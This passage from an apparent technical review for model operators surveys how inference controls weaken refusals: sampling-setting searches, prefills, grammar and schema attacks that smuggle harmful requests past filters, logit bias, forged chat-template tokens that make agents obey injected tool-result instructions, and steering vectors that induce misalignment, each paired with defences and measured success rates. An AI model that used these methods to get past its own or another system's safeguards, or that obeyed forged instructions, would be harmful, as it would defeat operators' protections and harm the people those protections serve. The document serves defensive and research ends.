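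Lin and colleagues ran BOA on eight models with 128 harmful prompts. Under default sampling settings, it found a harmful reply for 95.3% of prompts on Vicuna 7B, an early model with weak safeguards, but for only 7.0% on Llama 2 7B. On Llama 3.1 8B, it found one for 24.2% of prompts, about twice the 11.7% that random sampling found with the same computation.

Lin and colleagues compared sampling rules only on Llama 3.1 8B. With top-k set to 5, 10 or 20, BOA found harmful replies for more than 90% of prompts, far more than with top-p. For 30 of the 128 prompts, BOA found no harmful replies under the default settings but quickly found them once the settings changed. Lin and colleagues see this as support for Huang's idea that safety training overfits to the default settings.

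The two-token example suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the model could have been capable of the harmful replies all along, whatever settings its developers used in training. Its default settings, a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.6, remove nearly every unlikely token. Top-k sampling puts some of them back at every step.

The gap between 24% and 90% also needs some caution:

- BOA ran out of time on 69.5% of prompts under the default settings, so it ruled out a harmful reply for only about 6%. The 24.2% is a minimum.
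- The 90% doesn't mean that a user who sets top-k will succeed nine times in ten. BOA chooses tokens deliberately, while a user normally gets random draws.
- The replies it finds can be extremely rare. BOA accepts a harmful reply if it is at least one ten-thousandth as likely as a typical reply of the same length. Lin and colleagues compare this to one generation in 10,000, but any exact long reply is improbable. If a typical one has a probability of one in a billion, BOA will accept a harmful one at one in ten trillion.
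- They chose their judge model because it gave the highest discovery rate in a trial, which may have favoured a judge that is too easily satisfied.

BOA is therefore most useful for finding weaknesses before release. Tests with BOA also showed that latent adversarial training can help. This method teaches a model to stay safe while its internal activations are disturbed. On a model trained this way, the rate of harmful replies BOA found was zero under the default settings and only 2.3% with a top-k of 5.

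### What an operator can do

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) points out that a provider can block this kind of attack by not exposing the sampling controls. An honest operator can also block it by overwriting the sampling fields in each request before it reaches the engine.

An operator who wants varied output can keep a high temperature and protect refusals separately. Howard and colleagues' method first generates a few tokens greedily. If they look like the start of a refusal, the engine finishes the refusal and returns it. Otherwise, it discards them and samples as usual. At a temperature of 2, the method raised the share of refusals that survived from 91.9% to 98.3% and added only 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts. The method can't help when a jailbreak already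 makes the model comply under greedy decoding.

Setting the temperature to 0 for all users removes most, but not all, of the benefit of resending a refused request. In Larsen's tests, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical replies on all five runs at temperature 0 for only 17.6% of prompts, probably because of small rounding differences on the GPU. Users can also reword a request, which gives them another chance at any temperature, so operators still need to watch for people who keep retrying refused requests.

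## What if a user controls how a reply begins or what form it takes?

A user who can write the start of a reply, or dictate its format, can get past the refusals of most open-weight models. With a prefill, the user writes a token that leads to an answer, rather than sampling repeatedly until the engine happens to draw one. The model then continues from that token. Constrained decoding can have a similar effect, because a grammar or schema can force chosen text into the reply or block every token that would begin a refusal.

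### How a prefill changes the reply

A model normally draws each token of its reply, y_t, from a distribution that depends on the request x and on the reply so far:

y_t ~ P(· | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)).

With a prefill, the user fixes the first k tokens, written here as ŷ, and sampling starts at the next one:

y_(k+1) ~ P(· | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k).

A prefill leaves the weights, the request and the sampling rule unchanged. The model receives a single sequence of tokens, and nothing in it shows that the user, rather than the model, wrote the last few. In the earlier two-token example, the compliant token had a 1.8% chance at a temperature of 1. A prefill containing that token makes it certain, and the attack then works unless the model goes back to refusing later in the reply.

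The same text can be a much more effective attack at the start of the reply than in the user's message. Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* with short passages that imitate a model reasoning its way towards a harmful answer. Across 32 open-weight models, with reasoning off, the passages raised the average attack success rate by 5.0 percentage points when placed at the end of the user's message and by up to 41.4 points when placed at the start of the reply. Safety training includes many harmful user messages but few replies that have already begun to comply.

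### Why models rarely turn back

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, call this weakness shallow safety alignment. On their account, safety training acts mostly on the first few tokens of a reply. The probability of a harmful answer h is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h_1 | x) × P(h_2, h_3, … | x, h_1).

Training can make the whole answer unlikely by lowering only the first factor, the probability of h_1. If a prefill supplies h_1, the probability of completing the answer depends only on the second factor, the probability of the rest given h_1, which training may have left almost unchanged.

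Qi and colleagues took the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, which have had no safety training, and forced each reply to open with a few words of refusal. For Llama, the share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording. A model that learns only how to open a refusal can therefore look safe in an ordinary test.

They also compared each base model with its safety-trained version, token by token, on a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

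D = Σ_v p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)),

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for the next token v. It is zero when the models agree. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had mostly changed the opening. Prefilling five tokens of a harmful answer raised the attack success rate on the safety-trained Llama model from near zero to 42.1%, and 40 tokens raised it to 57.0%.

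Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once its reply has begun to comply. People who write example replies don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies. Once nearly all of those open with a refusal, it hardly ever penalises what the model would write after a different opening.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical reason why safety training tends to be shallow. Once a reply has opened with a refusal, even a base model predicts the rest of the refusal well. If it gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, small changes to the logits barely move the probabilities, because the matrix of derivatives linking the two has a squared norm below 2ε. Later tokens therefore contribute little to training. The proof assumes near-certainty,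 but the paper reports measured probabilities of around 0.5 for the exact next token, so the proof explains a tendency and doesn't show that training must always be shallow.

A model still represents a request as harmful when a prefill gets it to answer. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a simple classifier to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. A prefill cut a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's refusal rate from 100% to 3%, but the classifier still scored the requests the model answered as clearly harmful. The prefill could not have changed those scores, because the classifier reads the activations at the end of the prompt, before the prefill.

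In Kwon's test on a base model, blocking the early part of the reply from attending to the prefill cut the share of replies with harmful content from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left the share at 64%. Because a base model has no safety training to defeat, the prefill seems to work mainly through the ordinary tendency to continue a text.

That tendency applies anywhere in a reply. Lyu and colleagues let a reply begin as a refusal, then inserted a short harmful passage at a random point. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Anyone who can send a prefill can do the same, because a prefill can begin with part of a refusal.

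### How well prefills work on recent models

Most of this evidence comes from small or old models. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published results for 50 models from six providers, including several of the largest open-weight models of the time. They tested the models with 179 plainly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

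The researchers defined 23 strategies for writing a prefill, such as imitating system messages or citing invented research. For each request, they generated five variants of each strategy, mostly with an uncensored Gemma model, for a total of 115 prefills. They did not tailor any of the prefills to the model under attack.

Two judge models scored each reply without seeing the prefill. One rated from 0 to 5 how much the reply would help with the harmful request, and the other labelled it harmful or not. A reply counted as a success only if it got at least 4 from the first judge and a harmful label from the second. As a baseline, the researchers sent every request 115 times with no prefill, to separate the effect of prefilling from the effect of trying again. Retrying alone was enough to get harmful answers from some models, including an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, which gave a harmful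 answer to 83% of the requests in the baseline.

With the best single strategy for each model, the attack success rate ranged from 74% for GLM-4.7 to over 90% for DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking, gpt-oss-120b and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. The rate was much lower, about 32%, for Qwen3-Next Thinking, which reasons before it answers. When an attack counted as successful if any of the 23 strategies worked, the rate was close to 100% for nearly every model and 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking.

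The higher of these rates apply to a user who tries all 115 prefills and can recognise a good answer. A user with one strategy and five tries would get the lower rates, but only after picking the strategy that suits the model. The best all-round strategy averaged 73.7% across six large models, while a generic promise to help, the kind of prefill many earlier studies used, averaged only 19.6%.

That last figure suggests that protection in recent models reaches further into the reply than the shallow-alignment account implies. If safety training affected only the first few tokens, almost any opening that wasn't a refusal should work. Even so, a prefill that is specific to the request often gets past this protection.

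A test with only one style of prefill can therefore be misleading. Li and colleagues also attacked gpt-oss-120b with its reasoning switched off, and got harmful replies to between 9.5% and 35.2% of requests on three test sets. Struppek and colleagues skipped the reasoning too, but used every prefill strategy and got harmful replies to at least 99% of requests. The requests and judges differed between the studies, but the number of prefills probably explains much of the gap.

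Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones. In most families, attacks succeeded about as often at every size, counting success by any strategy, and in one Qwen3 family the larger models were more vulnerable. Li and colleagues also found no consistent benefit from size.

For reasoning models, Struppek and colleagues usually placed the prefill at the start of the reasoning. Many models then wrote harmful instructions in the reasoning but refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these responses as successful attacks, but a server that hides the reasoning from users would return only the refusal. gpt-oss-120b resisted prefills in its reasoning fairly well, with an attack success rate of 25% across all strategies. The rate approached 100% only when the prefill skipped the reasoning.

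The large drop in gpt-oss-120b's maths scores came from skipping its reasoning. A prefill written for that model kept the reasoning and imitated its usual safety check. With this prefill, the maths score fell by only 4.8 points, and the attack still succeeded on 92.2% of requests.

These scores measure whether a reply looked like actionable help to the judges, not whether it would cause real harm. Nobody checked whether the instructions were correct, because that would take sensitive expertise. Struppek and colleagues expect most answers to be largely correct, since the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. But the test requests were general and needed little reasoning, so the results are weaker evidence about the difficult technical steps where an attacker might most need help. The study also didn't compare the answers with what a search engine would find.

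### Defences against prefills

A developer can train a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on 256 examples, many of which began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. The success rate of a 40-token prefill attack fell from 57.0% to 4.5%, with little loss of general quality. The success rate of one attack that varied the sampling settings also fell, from 54.9% to 11.3%.

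Lyu and colleagues found that this kind of training carries over only partly to harmful text in the middle of a refusal. They trained the same Llama model in three ways and measured the attack success rate for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

| Training examples | Prefill, 25 tokens | Prefill, 100 tokens | Mid-refusal, 25 tokens | Mid-refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
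| Recovery from a prefill | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from the worst of 32 mid-refusal insertions | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Training on mid-refusal insertions gave the best protection overall, but a 100-token prefill still worked about a fifth of the time.

Other training methods also help unevenly. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of a reply 2.7 times as strongly as standard training did. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that prefills of 5 to 25 tokens succeeded at most 5.5% of the time on three models, but protection was weaker on others. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), protection faded gradually on a Llama model as the prefill grew longer, and training added little on Qwen3. The prefills in these tests were mostly simple agreement or the opening of a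 harmful answer, so it isn't clear how the defences would fare against as wide a range of prefills as Struppek and colleagues used in their study, which tested no defences.

An operator can also check for harm while the model is writing. Safety training concentrates its effect at the markers that open the model's turn in a conversation, so *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reinserts these markers partway through a reply and uses a small classifier to read the model's activations there. This kept refusals near 100% for prefills of up to 2,500 tokens, while a model trained to recover from such prefills refused only about 40% of the time at 500 tokens. *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025) instead trains the model itself to reassess the request and the reply as it writes, which adds less than 20% overhead.

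Ordinary filters also help. A filter on the user's message works just as well when the request includes a prefill, though users can still disguise the message. A filter on the output may be more useful. Struppek and colleagues judged replies with two openly available models, of 8 and 20 billion parameters, and counted an attack as successful only if both models flagged the reply. An operator running either model as a filter could therefore have blocked every reply counted as a success. The filter would also block some harmless replies and miss some harmful ones, and the study wasn't designed to measure how many.

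The simplest defence is to reject prefills altogether. That works only if the user has no other way to force text into the reply.

### Grammars and schemas as attacks

Constrained decoding applies a mask to the next-token probabilities. At each step, the engine sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and rescales the rest:

P_G(v) = P(v) / Σ_(u allowed) P(u) if token v is allowed, and 0 otherwise.

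In the two-token example, a grammar that excludes the refusal token raises the compliant token's chance from 1.8% to 100%. If the grammar allows only one token at each of several steps, it forces exact text into the reply, as a prefill does.

A schema is also a second input with its own field in the request, so a filter that checks only the conversation misses it. *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (Shuoming Zhang, Zhicheng Li and colleagues, 2025) tests what an attacker can do with that field. The version updated in November 2026 covers 13 open and closed models.

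In one attack, the user's message is harmless, and the schema forces the harmful request into the reply as fixed text. The attack succeeded 95.8% to 100% of the time on nine models behind a filter that read only the message. On three closed models, a filter that read the schema cut the average success rate from 95.8% to 7.9%.

A more elaborate attack splits the request between the message and the schema so that neither part looks harmful alone, and the model reassembles it. Without a schema filter, its average success rate was between 94.3% and 99.5% on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b. Llama Guard, a widely used safety filter, caught 1.7% of these schemas. GPT-4o, when asked to inspect the message and schema together, caught 24.2% of attacks. But the attack needs a capable model. It succeeded on only 24% of requests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

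The success rates with filters are less certain. Shuoming Zhang and colleagues calculated them by reducing the unfiltered rate in proportion to the share of attacks the filter caught. This assumes that filters catch successful and unsuccessful attacks equally often.

A grammar can also weaken refusals even if nobody designed it as an attack. Yitong Zhang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code*, asked ten models for malicious code while requiring the output to be valid Python. On five locally run models, the average attack success rate rose from 54.9% to 81.8%. On five models reached through commercial services, including GPT-5, it rose from 22.0% to 67.4%.

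The researchers argue that this works because safety training teaches models to refuse in ordinary sentences, which the grammar forbids. The model then has to write code, which it has had little training to do safely. It can still respond harmlessly, and GPT-5 often did so by writing a placeholder statement that does nothing. When the researchers removed that statement from the grammar, the attack's success rate on one test set rose from 55.5% to 70.3%.

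These figures also depend on the definition of success, which included any reply the judge model considered harmful, even if it only partly met the request. For GPT-5 on the other test set, the judge rated 50.1% of replies as harmful but only 19.1% as doing what the request asked. People who checked 100 replies agreed with the judge 87% of the time on whether a reply was harmful and 85% of the time on whether it did what the request asked.

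### Defences against harmful schemas

Yitong Zhang and colleagues propose training models to write harmless, unrelated code when a grammar rules out a refusal. On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, this cut the attack success rate under the Python grammar from 83.1% to 5.6%, while standard refusal training cut it only to 77.4%. An attacker who repeatedly tightened the grammar still succeeded no more than 12.6% of the time on any model. The training lowered one model's average score on ordinary coding tests from 53.7% to 46.9%, but had little effect on another's. Another drawback is that if the model wrongly refuses a legitimate request, the application receives valid code that does something else, with no sign that the model refused.

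Circuit Breakers, a training method that disrupts harmful activations as they form, reduced the success rate of the simpler schema attack from 84% to 32% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When Shuoming Zhang and colleagues combined that attack with a separate jailbreak in the user's message, the combination succeeded 78% of the time despite the defence. They suggest that engines should keep a few refusal tokens available whatever the grammar. Some output would then break the schema, so applications would need to handle refusals.

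Filtering the output seems less promising, because a harmful answer can look just like a record from a legitimate safety test. This is a problem for a provider whose customers include safety researchers, but a company that runs a model for its own staff can block both harmful answers and test records.

### Logit bias

A logit bias is a number that a request adds to the score of a chosen token before sampling. With a bias b_i on each token, the temperature formula becomes

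p_i = exp((z_i + b_i) / T) / Σ_j exp((z_j + b_j) / T).

In the two-token example, a bias of 4 on the compliant token makes both tokens equally likely. A large negative bias on the refusal token effectively bans it.

Real models can begin a refusal in many ways, so biasing a few tokens may not achieve much. There is little direct evidence, but Yitong Zhang and colleagues tested a related attack that repeatedly queries a model and builds a grammar to steer it away from refusing. The attack raised the average success rate only from 22.0% to 27.7% on the five commercially served models, and on the five local models it succeeded less often than simply asking. Logit bias is probably a weaker tool than a prefill or a schema, but an operator who blocks those two has little reason to leave logit bias open to untrusted users.

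### Who lets users set these controls?

Access to these controls varies widely and has changed quickly. The table combines the provider and engine documentation described earlier with what the researchers found when they tested.

| Control | Closed services | Hosts of open-weight models | vLLM on the operator's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Anthropic returns an error on Claude Fable 5.2; Gemini 3 continued from prefills in late 2025 | DeepSeek offered prefills in late 2025 | Any chat request can include one |
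| Schema or grammar | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accept schemas; OpenAI also accepts grammars for text sent to tools | Fireworks AI accepts grammars | Any request can include either; SGLang also supports both |
| Token bans and logit bias | Support differs between models | Depends on what the host passes on | Any request can include them |

A service can accept prefills without being easy to attack with them. When Li and colleagues tested commercial models, a prefill raised the attack success rate on one test set from 1.5% to 75.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 1.7% to 59.6% for DeepSeek V3.2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also accepted prefills at the time, but its rate rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%. Each result comes from a single style of prefill, so an attacker who tried several styles might do better.

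Shuoming Zhang and colleagues did not test Anthropic's models because the company's public interface had no schema feature at the time. None of these studies tested Fable 5.2, so it isn't clear whether a schema could get around its ban on prefills.

An operator who removes prefills from chat requests on a vLLM server also has to block the simpler completion format, in which the user writes the whole sequence, including the start of the reply. Li and colleagues used this format to attack open-weight models. A similar text-completion service for DeepSeek V3.2 gave harmful replies to 40.6% of requests without an attack and to 93.5% with one.

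Schemas are harder to give up because many applications need them. Most applications use only a few, so the operator can store approved schemas on the proxy and let users choose among them by name. Developers building new applications need to write their own schemas, so the operator would have to rely mainly on filtering the model's output.

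## Do prompt formatting, reasoning mode and internal steering change what a model refuses?

All three can change what a model refuses, though not always in the direction an operator would expect. Forged formatting can make a model treat text from an untrusted source as an instruction from the operator. Switching on reasoning makes some models refuse more and others refuse less. Steering a model towards a trait unrelated to refusal can also make it refuse less.

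### How formatting marks who is speaking

The chat template marks who is speaking with reserved tokens, which have their own entries in the model's vocabulary. The tokenizer can convert Qwen3's twelve-character marker for opening a turn into either one reserved token or six ordinary subwords, the fragments it uses for any other text. Both versions decode to the same characters, so a reader can't tell from a text log which one the model received.

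In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or tool output. If the attacker includes the text of a turn marker, vLLM normally converts it into the reserved token, even inside a tool result, so the hidden instruction looks like a new message from the system.

Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, measured how much this attack depends on the reserved token and how much on the text. They gave each of four open-weight models 400 tasks in which a tool result contained a forged system message telling the model to call a harmful tool. They sent the markers once as reserved tokens and once as ordinary subwords, and also tried plain role labels with no markers. The table shows how often each model called the attacker's tool.

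| Model | Reserved tokens | Same text as subwords | Plain role labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 39.7% | 51.6% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71.5% | 11.1% | 0.0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85.0% | 26.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 75.3% | 20.4% |

Subwords also make the prompt longer, but adding the same number of tokens elsewhere changed the success rate by less than 2 percentage points. The likely explanation is that reserved tokens appear only at real turn boundaries during training, so the model learns to treat the text after one as a new message.

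Qwen3-8B is the exception because it can recognise a forged turn by reasoning about the text alone. When reasoning was suppressed, the attack's success rate fell from 75.3% to 35.8% with subwords and rose slightly with reserved tokens. An operator who switches reasoning on may therefore weaken a defence against forged markers. An earlier test found no effect on this model, but it measured the probability of the harmful tool call, which was already so close to 100% that it could show little change.

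Operators can turn on a tokenizer option that splits markers in untrusted text into subwords, but it covers only the tokens that a model's configuration files declare as special. The files often omit the tokens that mark tool calls and tool results. Zhan and colleagues found this gap in 255 of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face. Forged messages built only from the omitted tokens still scored 9 to 20 points higher when the markers were read as reserved tokens than when they were split into subwords.

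An attacker can also adapt by replacing reserved tokens with ordinary ones that have similar vectors, the lists of numbers into which the model converts tokens before processing them. By searching for such substitutes and for other spellings, the researchers raised the success rate against the defended Llama model back to 92.2%, compared with 98.0% without the defence. The option is still worth using because it stops the simplest version of the attack on most models, but it doesn't justify giving an agent dangerous tools.

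These tests measure whether a model follows a third party's instruction, not whether it refuses a harmful request that a user makes openly. They also assume that no one has tampered with the template, though a malicious supplier could.

### How much the system prompt matters

The wording of the operator's system prompt can matter as much as the markers around it. Litvak (2026), in *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, tested 11 models as email agents under 10 system prompts. Each agent read 2,000 synthetic emails, half of them phishing, and decided whether to follow the link or block it. GPT-4o-mini let through fewer than 1% of the phishing emails when the prompt prioritised security, and 97% when it emphasised efficiency.

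The study's range from 1% to 97% shows that an operator can drastically alter a security decision without changing the weights, perhaps while only trying to make an assistant sound more helpful. But the study measures detection, not refusal. It includes no harmful requests, so the range doesn't show how far a system prompt could move refusal rates.

More specific instructions didn't always help. The best prompts told the model to look for particular signs of phishing, mainly a mismatch between the sender's domain and the link's domain. One combination of model and prompt caught 93.7% of phishing emails while blocking 3.8% of legitimate ones. But detection rates with these prompts fell by up to half when the attacker registered one domain and used it for both the sender and the link. Some models that already did well under general safety instructions caught up to 19 percentage points less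 phishing when told to look for specific signs.

The false-alarm rate is also low partly because 98.4% of the legitimate emails in the test set had matching domains. Real companies often link to other companies' services, and Litvak found that false alarms rose sharply on such emails. Operators should test a system prompt on their own traffic, and again whenever someone edits it.

### Does reasoning make a model safer?

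A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, or trace, before its final answer. Some models let users turn reasoning off, and gpt-oss has low, medium and high effort levels. More reasoning could help a model identify a request as harmful, but it could also produce a justification for answering.

The evidence on reasoning mode conflicts. In *The Cost of Thinking*, Yang (2026) tested four kinds of jailbreak on nine models and found that reasoning usually made the models easier to break. On Qwen3-8B, it raised the success rate of all four jailbreaks on both test sets, in one case from 13.0% to 26.0%. But reasoning sometimes lowered the success rate, as with one jailbreak on Qwen3-1.7B, where it fell from 75.6% to 55.2%.

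Some of Yang's largest differences come from comparing separate models, because two of the models tested, distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, can't switch reasoning off. One jailbreak succeeded 39.0% of the time on the distilled Llama 8B model and 0.2% of the time on Meta's own Llama 3 8B. Those two models were trained differently, which could explain the whole gap. The Qwen3 results are better evidence of reasoning's effect because the weights stay the same and only the reasoning setting changes.

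*SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also used that switch, with 1,128 harmful requests, and found that the effect of reasoning depends on model size. Reasoning made the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, riskier, but it made the middle-sized models safer, with more refusals and less usable answers. At 235 billion parameters, reasoning made the answers riskier again, which Gao and colleagues attribute to an excessive tendency to help. The result at that size rests on one model, so it may reflect how Alibaba trained that model more than how large models behave in general.

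Results on effort levels are just as mixed. Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Strong but Brittle*, found that two jailbreaks aimed at gpt-oss succeeded more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high effort. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports a large difference between effort levels for requests that split a harmful aim into fragments the model has to piece together. With no long document around the fragments, gpt-oss-120b responded safely 72% of the time at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high.

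The smaller gpt-oss-20b usually failed at low effort because it assembled the fragments correctly but didn't classify the result as harmful. Its traces were about 300 characters long at low effort and nearly 2,000 at medium.

### How early the outcome is settled

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and gpt-oss-20b on about 2,500 harmful and 2,900 harmless prompts. A simple classifier could use a model's activations at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. Its balanced accuracy was 76% to 88%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

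Being able to predict an outcome doesn't prove that the reasoning has no influence on it. So the researchers also cut each trace short at several points and drew eight final answers from each. If a share q of those answers are refusals, the remaining uncertainty is

4q(1 − q),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. After only the first 20% of the trace, the average was below 0.2 for every model. A split of about 95 to 5 would give that value, so the answers nearly always agreed.

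In 15% to 34% of the reasoning traces, the model appeared to reconsider, switching at least once between leaning towards refusing and leaning towards answering. But 71% to 92% of those switches made no significant difference to the final response.

Turning reasoning on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts. Where the outcome changed, no model improved on both harmful and harmless requests. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo and Phi-4 generally complied with more requests, including harmful ones, while gpt-oss-20b refused more, including harmless ones.

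### Why the reasoning studies disagree

Model size can't explain all of the disagreement. Qwen3-8B is one of the middle-sized models that became safer with reasoning in SafeRBench, yet Yang found that reasoning made it more compliant, as did Ri and colleagues. The difference in requests probably matters more. Gao and colleagues sent harmful requests unmodified, while Yang wrapped them in jailbreaks, many of which give the model a pretext for complying. About a third of the harmful responses Yang collected mentioned educational purposes, which suggests that the model complied because its reasoning had produced a justification.

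Fragmented requests reverse this, because the model has to do some reasoning before it can recognise anything to refuse. Ri and colleagues may have found the outcome settled so early because a model can recognise a plainly harmful or plainly harmless request as it reads the prompt. They cite research on ordinary reasoning tasks, where the final answer is much harder to predict from early activations when the question is difficult.

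Training probably matters as well. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about its safety policy before answering, and it was the only one of the four models in Ri's study to refuse more with reasoning on. The same training could explain why more reasoning effort helped it with fragmented requests. The jailbreaks that worked at every effort level interfere with the reasoning, so longer reasoning gives little protection against them.

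The studies also judged different text. Ri and colleagues scored only the final answer. Yang's instructions to the judge models include an example in which the "answer" contains the model's reasoning, so the judges probably read the reasoning traces too. A trace that discusses harmful methods before the model refuses could then count as a successful attack. This would raise the measured attack success rate only in reasoning mode, because the model produces no trace when reasoning is off.

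Yang also reports that about 80% of harmful responses contained refusal wording, and takes this as evidence that the models knew the requests were harmful. But the list of refusal phrases includes "never" and "is not", which appear in almost any long text, so the figure is greatly inflated and doesn't support that conclusion.

One proposed fix is to insert a short safety check at the start of the reasoning. Yang found that this cut the success rate of most jailbreaks on the larger Qwen3 models to nearly zero, but tested only harmful requests, and a model that refused everything would also score zero. Ri and colleagues tested a comparable method on both harmful and harmless requests. On Olmo, it lowered compliance with harmful requests from 70.6% to 30.7%, but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 21.2% to 49.1%.

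An operator can't assume that either setting is safe. If users can change the reasoning switch or effort level through the chat template's variables, the operator should lock the value at the proxy or test refusals at every value users can choose, using both harmful and harmless prompts.

### What a steering vector does

A steering vector is a direction that someone adds to a model's internal activations while it runs, to make it more truthful, for example, or less inclined to flatter. The weights stay the same. To make one, researchers commonly run the model on pairs of examples that show a trait and its opposite, then average the difference in activations. If h is the activation at a chosen layer, v the vector and m its strength, the engine replaces h with

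h + m·v.

A negative m pushes the model away from the trait. The operator has to add this step inside the engine, so a user who can only send ordinary requests normally can't add it.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering towards unrelated traits affects refusals. It used 100 harmful requests and six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama 2, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families. Depending on the trait, steering raised the attack success rate by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50.

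The changes were usually under 15 percentage points for plain requests and often over 30 when the researchers added a simple jailbreak. Changes for plain requests were sometimes much larger. For example, steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness raised the rate from 4% to 42%.

The name of a trait is a poor guide to its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally weakened refusals, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs strengthened them. Yuxiao Li and colleagues explain this through the refusal direction, the same direction that people remove from the weights to make uncensored models. If r is a vector of length 1 in that direction, steering moves the activation along it by

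m × |v| × cos(v, r),

where |v| is the length of the steering vector and cos(v, r) measures how closely the two directions align, from −1 for opposite to 1 for identical. A vector of length 10 with a cosine of −0.3, applied at a strength of 1.5, pushes the activation 4.5 units away from refusal, whatever trait it was meant to produce.

On five of the six models, this cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in how much different vectors changed the attack success rate under one of the jailbreaks. It explained almost none on the smallest, Qwen2.5 3B. Computing the cosine before deploying a vector takes little compute and can give an operator an early warning, but the operator will still need to test refusals with the vector switched on.

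### Correcting a steering vector

The obvious fix is to subtract the part of the steering vector that lies along the refusal direction. The March audit reported that this consistently reduced the vector's effect on safety. In August, Li and Kasneci (2026), who also worked on the audit, found in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* that it wasn't enough. They tested the fix on three models, steering each towards corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking or self-awareness. The table shows average attack success rates across plain requests and six jailbreaks.

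| Model | No steering | Steered | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Their explanation is that refusal depends on several directions, and a given steering vector doesn't always disturb the best-known one. Protecting that direction doesn't protect the others.

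The last column shows their alternative, which learns a direction to remove from each steering vector. The method searches for the direction whose removal best restores refusals of harmful requests, while keeping the steered behaviour close to the original and refusals of harmless requests no more frequent than in the unsteered model. It was trained on three jailbreaks, and the benefit carried over to three unseen ones.

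The corrected vectors kept an average of 88% of the originals' intended effect on Qwen2.5 14B and had a slightly stronger effect than the originals on the other two models. The second constraint held only approximately, as the corrected vectors caused up to 4.2 points more refusals than the uncorrected ones on borderline but harmless prompts, with the largest increases on Llama. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well the method would work on the much larger models that many companies now run.

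An attacker can also build a steering vector to cause harm. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B to write insecure code, then subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's to get a vector. When they added this vector to the original model's activations, the model gave harmful answers in all 16 categories of request they tested, most of them unrelated to code. Without the vector, it gave almost none. The effect grew with steering strength up to a point, beyond which the output became less coherent.

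A steering vector, stored in a small separate file, can therefore produce much of the effect of harmful fine-tuning. An operator who compares the model's weights with the developer's published copy would find no difference. Anyone who downloads a vector should treat it with the same suspicion as downloaded weights.

### Expert routing

A mixture-of-experts model splits some of its layers into many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A small router scores the experts, picks the k highest, and combines their outputs:

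y = Σ_(i in top k) g_i × E_i(x),

where x is the activation entering the layer, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i is the weight the router gives it. The largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters but uses about 22 billion for any one token.

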